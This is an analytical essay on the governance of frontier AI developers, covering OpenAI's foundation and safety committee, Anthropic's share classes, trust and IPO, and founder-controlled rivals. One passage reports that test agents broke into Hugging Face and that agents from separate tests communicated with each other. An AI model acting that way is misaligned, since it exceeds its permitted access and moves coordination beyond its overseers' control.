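Imagine that OpenAI has finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A competitor is about to release a similar model, and each week of delay will cost OpenAI $100 million in sales.

The model goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that works under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The group assesses how dangerous the model could be and whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose the group concludes that the safeguards barely meet the standard, because testers got around them twice in the final week, and recommends releasing the model with extra monitoring.

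The group cannot approve the release. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), that decision belongs to the chief executive or someone he designates. Altman accepts the recommendation and sets the release for Monday.

The committee can now let the release go ahead, ask for more data or stop it. It might decide that two failures in a week are too many and require another month of work, even though the model met the company's standard. It would have to ignore the roughly $400 million in lost sales.

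If Altman released the model anyway, the foundation could presumably sue to enforce its contract. It could also replace the company's directors, and the new board could dismiss him. If the committee itself allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could take action against the foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. In either case, the release could be complete before the dispute was resolved.

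On paper, this gives the committee a strong veto. Its weakness is that the committee's part-time directors rely on the company's staff to tell them what is happening. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help with this oversight, though it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization."

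A veto over releases also does little about harm that models cause before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. OpenAI staff had noticed agents from separate tests communicating with each other as early as May but did not grasp the significance, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of its investigation. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened earlier if it had known enough.

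### The same people on both boards

The main objection to OpenAI's design is that the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the foundation had ten directors in early September 2026, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly be using that power on themselves.

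Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told reporters at the time of the conversion that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the final agreement is better than the earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that, for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

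Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor's own company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both companies are OpenAI customers. The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

OpenAI says it chose overlapping boards to avoid "fragmented governance". Its *Built to benefit everyone* called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." A completely separate foundation board might know too little about the company to supervise it. To address this, OpenAI has a few directors who sit only on the foundation's board but can watch the company closely. One of them, Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer and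 receives everything its directors regularly receive.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second such director, Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). His appointment suggests that the company does not want a committee that approves everything.

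His appointment improves the committee more than it changes the balance of the board. The foundation had promised the attorneys general that within a year of the conversion it would have a second director who served only the foundation. The California agreement refers to a "current" director, which suggests that someone would leave the company's board. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, so nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Kolter and Christiano may be a minority on the committee too. When OpenAI reorganized the committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter and three others who now sit on both boards.

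Kolter testified that the committee has delayed models, so Weissman's criticism is now too strong. But the company apparently accepted those delays without an argument. It is still unknown whether the committee would win against a chief executive who badly wanted to release a model.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years before leaving its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity he had funded by turning it into a moneymaking business and enriching themselves.

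The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because substantial evidence supported the jury's finding on when the three-year time limit ran out, which was a question of fact.

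Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) emphasized that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Nor did they rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a competing business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate the conversion, but it removes a serious obstacle to an IPO unless an appeal succeeds. It also leaves the attorneys general as the main outsiders who can hold the foundation to its mission.

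### What would survive an IPO

Selling shares to the public would not automatically end any of the foundation's powers. But some would be easier to weaken than others, and OpenAI might come under pressure to weaken them before a sale.

| Power or condition | Where it is written | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | Company charter, through the Class N shares | The foundation, after giving the attorneys general 21 days' notice |
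| Vetoes over a sale, a new mission or new voting shares | Company charter | The foundation, with the same notice for a change of control or mission |
| Considering only the mission in safety decisions | Company charter and the state agreements | The company with the foundation's approval, though the states could object |
| The committee's approval right | Contract between the foundation and the company, which the state agreements require | The foundation and the company could amend it, but must send California any material changes |
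| Foundation-only directors, an independent majority and annual public reports | The state agreements | The foundation, if the states agree to relax the terms |

The Class N shares are the most secure of these because the company and its investors cannot take them away, but the foundation can give them up. Under the memorandum, the foundation's board makes that decision, and California is entitled to 21 days' notice but has no veto. Bonta or his successor could still go to court if giving up control would betray the charity's purpose, though 21 days is not long to prepare a case of that size. Large investors or the banks managing an IPO might ask for weaker foundation rights in return for a higher price. The foundation's board would decide whether to agree, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board.

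The committee's contract is more vulnerable because those nine directors are on both sides of it and outsiders cannot read it. Removing the approval right entirely would break the promise to the states, but narrowing the definition of "safety and security" might attract little attention.

OpenAI's agreement with California ends only if both parties consent in writing, and any dispute about it goes to a court in San Francisco. But voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a future one could agree to looser terms or neglect to enforce the existing ones. This risk would matter more after a listing. OpenAI would probably be a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and so exempt from the exchange's requirement that a majority of directors be independent, which would leave only the agreements with the states to require it.

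The attorneys general required the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the corporate charter. Public shareholders would have a strong interest in keeping it out.

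In September the group asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive an IPO. OpenAI's draft S-1 may contain the answer, but it is still confidential.

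## Anthropic's design: a listed company its shareholders do not control

In November 2026, public investors bought shares in Anthropic, accepting the kind of company that OpenAI may one day offer them. Seven co-founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote and a trust chooses most of the directors, so other shareholders have a claim on the profits but very little say in how the company is run.

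### The argument for listing

Anthropic's case for raising money from public investors begins with its safety work. The most capable models may behave in ways that weaker ones don't, so researchers need to study frontier models to understand the dangers. Those models take enormous computing power, which only a company with large revenues and willing investors can afford. As Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

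Investors who put in this much money would normally get votes, which they could use to demand faster releases or less spending on safety. Anthropic therefore sells them a share of the profits and keeps most of the votes for people it trusts with the mission. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders also thought that laws and norms did not yet restrain AI companies as they restrain the makers of other powerful technologies, so the company would have to supply some of the restraint itself.

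The argument depends on what competitors would do without Anthropic. If they would build dangerous models anyway, a more careful developer among the leaders could help by testing the newest models and showing rivals which precautions are practical. But another well-funded leader could also speed up the race. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Much of the new money will therefore pay for more capable models. Any developer with a safety team could also use the same argument to raise money.

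Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. That conclusion now looks slightly too harsh, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks.

### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The basic offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The underwriters' option added 147 million shares and brought the total raised to $93.5 billion.

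Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold shares to seven technology companies in a private placement, meaning that it chose the buyers and did not register the shares with the SEC. According to Anthropic, the placement covered 313 million nonvoting shares, and the two sales together raised $119.5 billion before fees.

Public investors paid $93.5 billion for only about 6% of the company. Nearly all of that money went to Anthropic, which fits the claim that the company listed to pay for computing power. But the listing also gives employees and early investors a market to sell their shares in later, which would have been valuable to them even if Anthropic had needed no cash.

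### The five share classes

Most companies with special founder shares have two classes of stock, but Anthropic has five, two of which consist of a single share each. The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's S-1 and Lichtenberg's account of the filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share; the whole class has 49.9% of the vote | Full |
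| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
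| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

Class A shareholders can vote on general matters, which include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. But Anthropic warned them in the S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They can still sell their shares, and they have the same claim on profits as other shareholders. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans no dividends, so for now they can make money only if the share price rises.

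Class N lets a large business partner own a stake without gaining influence over the company. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic and competes with it. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares and gain a vote. This slightly dilutes existing Class A votes but does not affect the founders' majority. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds roughly 847 million Class N shares, or 5% of the company. These shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price.

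Class E stock gives employees a separate vote on a short list of subjects, but no money. Their financial stake comes from the other stock they receive as pay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the subjects of the Class E vote as specified protections.

### How one share outvotes all the others

The Class F share always has 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes rises and falls with the number of Class A shares.

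Suppose there are 1,000 Class A shares with one vote each. They carry the remaining 49.9% of the votes, so the total is 1,000 ÷ 0.499, or about 2,004, and the Class F share has about 1,004. If every other shareholder opposes the founders, the founders still win by about 1,004 votes to 1,000.

Suppose Anthropic sells another 1,000 Class A shares. Class F then has about 2,008 votes against Class A's 2,000, so the sale does not dilute the founders' voting power as it would if they held ordinary ten-vote shares.

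The co-founders' actual margin is wider because they also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own roughly 9% of the company. Those shares and Class F give them about 55% of the general vote, and probably more, since Class N shares don't vote.

The seven co-founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. A majority of those still in Founder LLC, currently four of the seven, must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes generally follow the Class A vote, which leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. For example, if three founders favored a merger, three opposed it and one abstained, and Class A holders split 60% to 40% in favor, about 602 of the 1,004 votes would go to the merger and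 402 against it.

This rule gives the public some influence, but only when the founders are badly divided. All seven are still at the company, so such a split may not happen often.

### Giving away the money but keeping the votes

Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price, this would come to about $16 billion per founder and $112 billion for all seven. Each would keep about $4 billion, and together they would own just under 2% of the company.

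If the co-founders held ordinary founder shares, keeping a promise like this would mean losing control. A founder's ten-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when they change hands, so a founder who gives away most of them also loses most of the votes. Class F avoids this by separating votes from financial ownership. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

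The pledge supports Anthropic's claim that its founders are not keeping control to make themselves richer. Someone who expects to give away four-fifths of a fortune has less to gain personally from a risky release. They still have reason to want a high share price, because it increases what they can give away, and the $4 billion they would keep is still a large personal stake. The pledge also means that people with 2% of the company could eventually outvote those who own the other 98%. That would alarm investors who worry about founders wasting their money, because the founders would bear very little of the loss.

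### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove four of the seven directors, so the founders' majority does not let them choose most of the board. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors. Under the original plan, its share would grow to a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

An ordinary trust looks after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is instead a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim. It shares the company's aim of combining profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Since humanity can't easily sue, the trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. At OpenAI, two elected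 attorneys general can take the nonprofit to court. Morley and colleagues' description of Anthropic's trust includes nobody with a comparable public role.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but the trustees make the decision. Trustees serve one-year terms, so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether they should stay.

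Four of the trust's five seats had trustees when Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. None of them sits on the company's board, which avoids the problem at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors would mostly be removing themselves if they removed the company's directors.

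However, none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and AI safety is what the current trustees most obviously lack. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Such a body may be able to catch self-dealing or plain recklessness, but a trustee who has to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities will depend heavily on other people's advice.

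The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an unreasonable expense. The trust also gets advance notice of certain actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong forum post.

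The trust does not run the company or set its strategy. It can't order Anthropic to cancel a release, as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can with OpenAI. Instead, it has to choose directors willing to stop one, and replace them if they turn out not to be. Anthropic's charter also lets those directors weigh lost sales against the danger of a release, because it gives them the usual balancing duty of a PBC and lacks OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

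### The board and its empty seat

By early October the trust had filled three of its four board seats. It had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, held the two seats for directors elected by common shareholders. Yasmin Razavi held a seat that belonged to preferred shareholders.

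Jay Kreps resigned from the trust's fourth board seat in May, and the seat was still empty on October 7, as loops complained at the time. The trust is supposed to choose a majority of the board, but the vacancy left its directors with only three of six votes. Under the charter in force that October, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three trust directors had wanted to block a release and the other three had wanted to go ahead, Amodei could have decided the outcome. For at least four months, then, the trust lacked the majority that Anthropic presents as its main safeguard, and it could have fixed this by appointing one person.

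As a controlled company, Anthropic can put insiders on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust chose.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power over the board has never been unconditional. Morley and colleagues describe three ways of changing the trust's powers under the original agreements. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against trustees who misused their position. The required supermajority would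 grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and its commitment needed to be harder to undo.

The failsafe made the trust acceptable to investors. If the trustees had filled the board with people who refused to sell anything, the investors could have removed them. Investors in OpenAI have no such power over its foundation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a paper on OpenAI's structure noted this difference and described Anthropic's structure as the better model. But the failsafe also meant that a trust created to resist investors could last only as long as enough of them tolerated it.

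The IPO changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders, through their Class F share, can now do so if the employees join them. Outside investors can no longer do so against the founders' wishes in any general vote, because 49.9% of the votes is not a majority, let alone a supermajority.

Stokel-Walker asked who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Suppose the trust has filled all its seats and its four directors think a new model is too dangerous to release, but the Amodeis and the remaining director disagree. The board votes four to three to hold the model back. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to reverse this, since shareholders don't vote on releases and Class F cannot remove the trust's directors. If Dario Amodei released the model anyway, the board could dismiss him.

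The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. Persuading a whole company takes longer than holding a board meeting, so the trust could probably delay the release even if it lost in the end. If most of the staff agreed that the model was dangerous, the founders would not be able to overrule the trust.

Employees may well side with their chief executive, though. In 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back to OpenAI, and most of the directors who had fired him left. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees can make the same threat, and now have a formal role as well. They also own stock, and they would be settling a dispute between their bosses. But many joined because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and they know more about its models than any outside shareholder.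 To win a serious dispute with the founders, the trust will have to convince the employees.

### Who gained and lost power in the IPO

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give them extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. In September Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data analysis company, also has a founder share class whose votes adjust automatically. That class keeps Palantir's three founders just below half of the total vote, while Anthropic's puts its seven just above half before counting their other shares.

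The founders gained the most. They went from owning a modest minority of the stock to deciding every general vote. They can fill the three board seats that the trust does not control, and no one can win a shareholder vote to change the charter without them. With about 9% of the company, they would have needed the large outside investors to form a supermajority of stockholders against the trust, but if Mowshowitz is right, they now need only the employees.

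The early investors lost the most. Their preferred stock had let them elect a director, and if Anthropic issued certain kinds of stock without that director's approval, for example for a new employee option plan, provisions protecting investors from dilution would take effect. After the IPO there is no preferred class to elect a director. The investors also lost their means of removing the trust. They apparently thought these losses were worth accepting for a listing that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above the valuation at which private investors had bought stock in May.

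Employees gained a vote on a few matters where they previously had only whatever votes came with their stock. The new public shareholders had no earlier stake to lose, and they could read the terms before they bought.

The trust still elects the same four directors, but it is now safer from investors and more exposed to the founders. Whether this is an improvement depends on which group is more likely to put profit ahead of safety. The new arrangement is clearly better if the main danger is a fund manager who wants higher earnings, but worse if it is that the seven founders, who have spent years building the company and believe the world needs it to win, will misjudge their own models. The trust was the part of the original design that could have guarded against the founders' misjudgment, and the IPO weakened its ability to do so.

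### When the founders leave

The founders' control has no fixed end date. The Class F share disappears only if the number of the seven founders in Founder LLC stays below three for 90 consecutive days. If the number falls to two but a third founder returns within those 90 days, the share remains.

This rule could eventually let two people direct 50.1% of the general vote at one of the largest companies in the world, possibly after they had given away most of their shares. If only three founders remained in the LLC, any two of them, such as the Amodei siblings, would form a majority.

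Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, with one vote per share. But only about a third of the board will come up for election each year, because directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Companies used to adopt staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority. Large American companies have mostly abandoned them, as KSL notes, since electing every director annually makes a board more responsive to shareholders.

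A buyer who won every election at Anthropic would still not control the company as long as the trust chose most of the directors. The Class T share has no expiration date, so the trust should outlast the founders. It will also become much more important when they leave, because it will no longer share power with a group that holds a majority of the general vote. Its trustees will still choose their own successors.

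Anthropic has also planned for the possible loss of Class T. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That is a much weaker protection, because the new holder could choose directors with a very different idea of what benefits the public.

### Founder control with a mission attached?

Critics see the structure as ordinary founder control, presented more appealingly. The founders chose the mission, appointed the first trustees, run the company day to day and decide every general shareholder vote. If someone a trustee appointed becomes a serious obstacle, the founders can appeal to the employees they hired. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Popular AI points out that the arrangement concentrates authority over Claude in a small group, and that buying shares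 or paying for a subscription doesn't give anyone else much influence over its decisions.

Secrecy makes the trust harder to defend. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. loops worried that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, and argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should publish both. Anthropic revealed much more about its governance in the S-1 later that month, but by then the trust had been choosing directors for years under terms that outsiders could not check.

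Anthropic replies that somebody has to control the company, and that its co-founders are, in the words of its S-1, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ordinary shareholders could in effect sell their votes to whoever offered the most for their shares. The founders can't be bought out in this way, and their pledge to give away most of their equity makes them less likely to want a buyout.

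Anthropic's design also compares well with Meta's. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and can elect the whole board. Anthropic's founders can elect only three of its seven directors. If Zuckerberg decided to release a dangerous model, a director who objected would need his goodwill to keep the job. If Amodei made the same decision, a director chosen by Anthropic's trust could object without depending on his goodwill to stay on the board.

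The critics are closer to the truth about who would win a determined fight, because the founders have the final say as long as the employees support them. But calling the trust decorative goes too far. It can appoint people who would obstruct a bad decision, and to defeat it the founders would have to make their case to the whole staff. That could be embarrassing enough to keep some disputes from getting that far.

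The trust's strength therefore depends heavily on whom it appoints. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or advised very large organizations and don't depend on Anthropic for their careers, so they could probably vote against Amodei without much risk to themselves. It is less clear that they would recognize when to do so. None of them is an AI researcher, nor are any of the trustees who could replace them. Appointing an alignment researcher to the trust's empty board seat would have addressed this criticism more directly than anything in the S-1.

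## The case for an ordinary company under founder control

OpenAI and Anthropic each built an unusual structure to stop investors from taking over their missions, while Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations whose founders hold most of the votes. The case for this second design is that a frontier developer needs nothing beyond it. A company that earns a lot from advertising can pay for AI without rushing each model to market, and founders who can't be outvoted can ignore investors who want quicker returns.

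Alphabet's board made a version of this case in 2026, when some shareholders asked for equal votes. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) says the share structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and helps the company pursue large projects such as its work on AI. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives a similar answer. The reasoning is close to Anthropic's case for its founders' Class F share, although neither board presented founder control as a safety measure.

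### Paying for AI with other profits

Meta made an operating profit of $83.3 billion in 2025, nearly twice the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI was on course to burn in 2026. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that revenue from two of Alphabet's older businesses, search and cloud computing, had risen 17% and 82% in a year. A developer with this much income could hold back a model for three months without worrying about how to pay for the next one.

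Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014, has said he feels no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, for example by selling advertisements. OpenAI was testing advertisements at the time. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do research without worrying much about revenue.

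Google's history gives this argument some support. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its profits let it hold LaMDA back, which it did partly because it feared for its reputation. But it was unwilling to fall behind a competitor, and it released a chatbot of its own within four months of ChatGPT's release.

A rich parent company also has other uses for its resources. Many DeepMind researchers are frustrated that they can't get enough of Google's AI chips while Google's cloud business sells them to competitors such as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. A safety team inside such a company may have to compete for chips with paying customers and with colleagues training the next model.

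### How few shares the founders need

| Company | Founders in control | Share of votes | Approximate share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | 12% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% just after the IPO | 42% |

The last column shows the founders' shares divided by all shares outstanding. The Alphabet figure assumes that Page, like Brin, has about one nonvoting share for each ten-vote share. Musk's figure is rougher, because it combines his votes in June with the number of shares in October.

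A founder who owns all of a company's ten-vote shares, and no others, keeps a majority of the votes until those shares fall to one-eleventh of the total, or about 9%. At that point the other shareholders own ten one-vote shares for each of the founder's shares, so the votes are tied. Zuckerberg is still comfortably above this limit.

Page and Brin still hold a majority of Alphabet's votes because its roughly 5.4 billion Class C shares carry none. If each of those shares had one vote, the founders would have about 42% of the total. Alphabet pays its employees partly in Class C stock, which lets it reward them without diluting the founders' control. The shareholders who asked for equal votes say that most outside investors opposed creating this class, and that the founders and other insiders used their ten-vote shares to approve it.

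Other investors clearly dislike these arrangements. The proposers estimate that 98% of the votes from unaffiliated Class A shares at Alphabet, and 88% of outside shareholders at Meta, supported one vote per share in 2025. The proposals failed that year and again in 2026. Based on the number of shares of each class that Meta (2026) reported for its May meeting, Zuckerberg had about 66% of the votes present, enough to win even if every other voter had opposed him. Another proposal asked Meta only to publish its voting results separately for each share class, which would have shown how often outside investors disagreed with him, but the board called this unnecessary.

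### What the accounts leave out

Alphabet and Meta publish full quarterly accounts, but outsiders can learn little from them about frontier AI. Alphabet reports results for Google's consumer services, its cloud business and a group of smaller companies. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* explains that the cost of developing the company's general AI models falls under "Alphabet-level activities", a category previously called unallocated corporate costs. The accounts therefore show no separate profit or loss for Google DeepMind.

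Meta divides all its costs between its apps and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. In 2025 the apps accounted for 82% of its $117.7 billion in costs, and Reality Labs for 18%. An investor can therefore see roughly what Meta spends on headsets and glasses, but not what it spends on training models, let alone on testing them for dangerous abilities.

This suits a company that wants to keep its roadmap from competitors, and it gives large companies an advantage over Anthropic, whose accounts are almost entirely about AI. It also means Alphabet could halve DeepMind's safety budget with no visible change in Alphabet's published results.

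### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders did not think belonging to an ordinary company was enough. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release it, according to a biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby that Axios described.

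DeepMind's founders proposed options including a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

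Google did not publicly explain its refusal, but its financial reasons are easy to guess. It had covered DeepMind's large losses for years and would have given up control just as the research was becoming valuable. DeepMind also had a weak bargaining position. It lost £477 million in 2019, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted less than two years at that rate, and frontier research has become far more expensive since. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to look for a partner like Microsoft, as OpenAI did, or go public.

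Mallaby's account therefore supports the argument about money. After the negotiations failed, DeepMind had a parent that could pay for nearly anything, but its founders had no legal power over how Google used their work. Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to prevent the agreement and resigned after he failed.

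### How xAI reached the stock market

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 2024 the company had dropped this status without announcing it, and the public found out only when CNBC reported the change in August 2025. During those months, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

xAI took over Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both companies in each deal. By the time of the second, xAI no longer had a public-benefit duty, and its new parent was an ordinary Texas corporation.

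Musk had long resisted taking SpaceX public, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. He likely changed his mind partly because of the cost of AI. In 2025 SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, but its AI business lost $6.4 billion and its rocket business lost $0.7 billion. AI also took $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion in capital spending that year, and more than three-quarters in the first quarter of 2026. These figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is much more informative about AI than Alphabet's or Meta's accounts because SpaceX reports AI as a separate business.

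SpaceX's operations brought in $6.8 billion in cash in 2025, about a third of what it spent on rockets, satellites and data centers, so it was not paying for AI out of other profits. The rest had to come from savings, investors and lenders. The IPO raised $75 billion in June 2026. Anthropic, a direct competitor, had also agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power from SpaceX's data centers (Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026)). That is $15 billion a year, or about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

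Musk's control is more secure than Zuckerberg's, because the holders of SpaceX's ten-vote Class B shares also elect a majority of the directors by themselves. Musk could sell enough stock to lose his overall majority and still choose most of the board, as long as he held more than half of the Class B votes. According to the Miami Herald, he had 93.6% of Class B when SpaceX filed, and only a majority of that class can remove him as chief executive and chairman, so removing him would require his own vote.

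SpaceX's filing has 36 pages of risk factors, the warnings a company gives investors about what could go wrong. They begin with Starship, the company's new rocket. SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit, perhaps on as many as a million satellites, and warns that these will make economic sense at scale only if Starship becomes fully reusable. It also warns that regulators may not approve so many satellites. Both warnings are about whether SpaceX can build its AI infrastructure quickly and cheaply enough. The harm that AI might do to other people appears in the filing partly as a legal cost, since SpaceX expects to pay about $530 million over disputes it inherited from xAI and X (*The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026)).

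### Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong

A developer without a rich parent company may have to go public while it is still small. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Each raised roughly $600 million, less than a hundredth of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised from private investors four months later.

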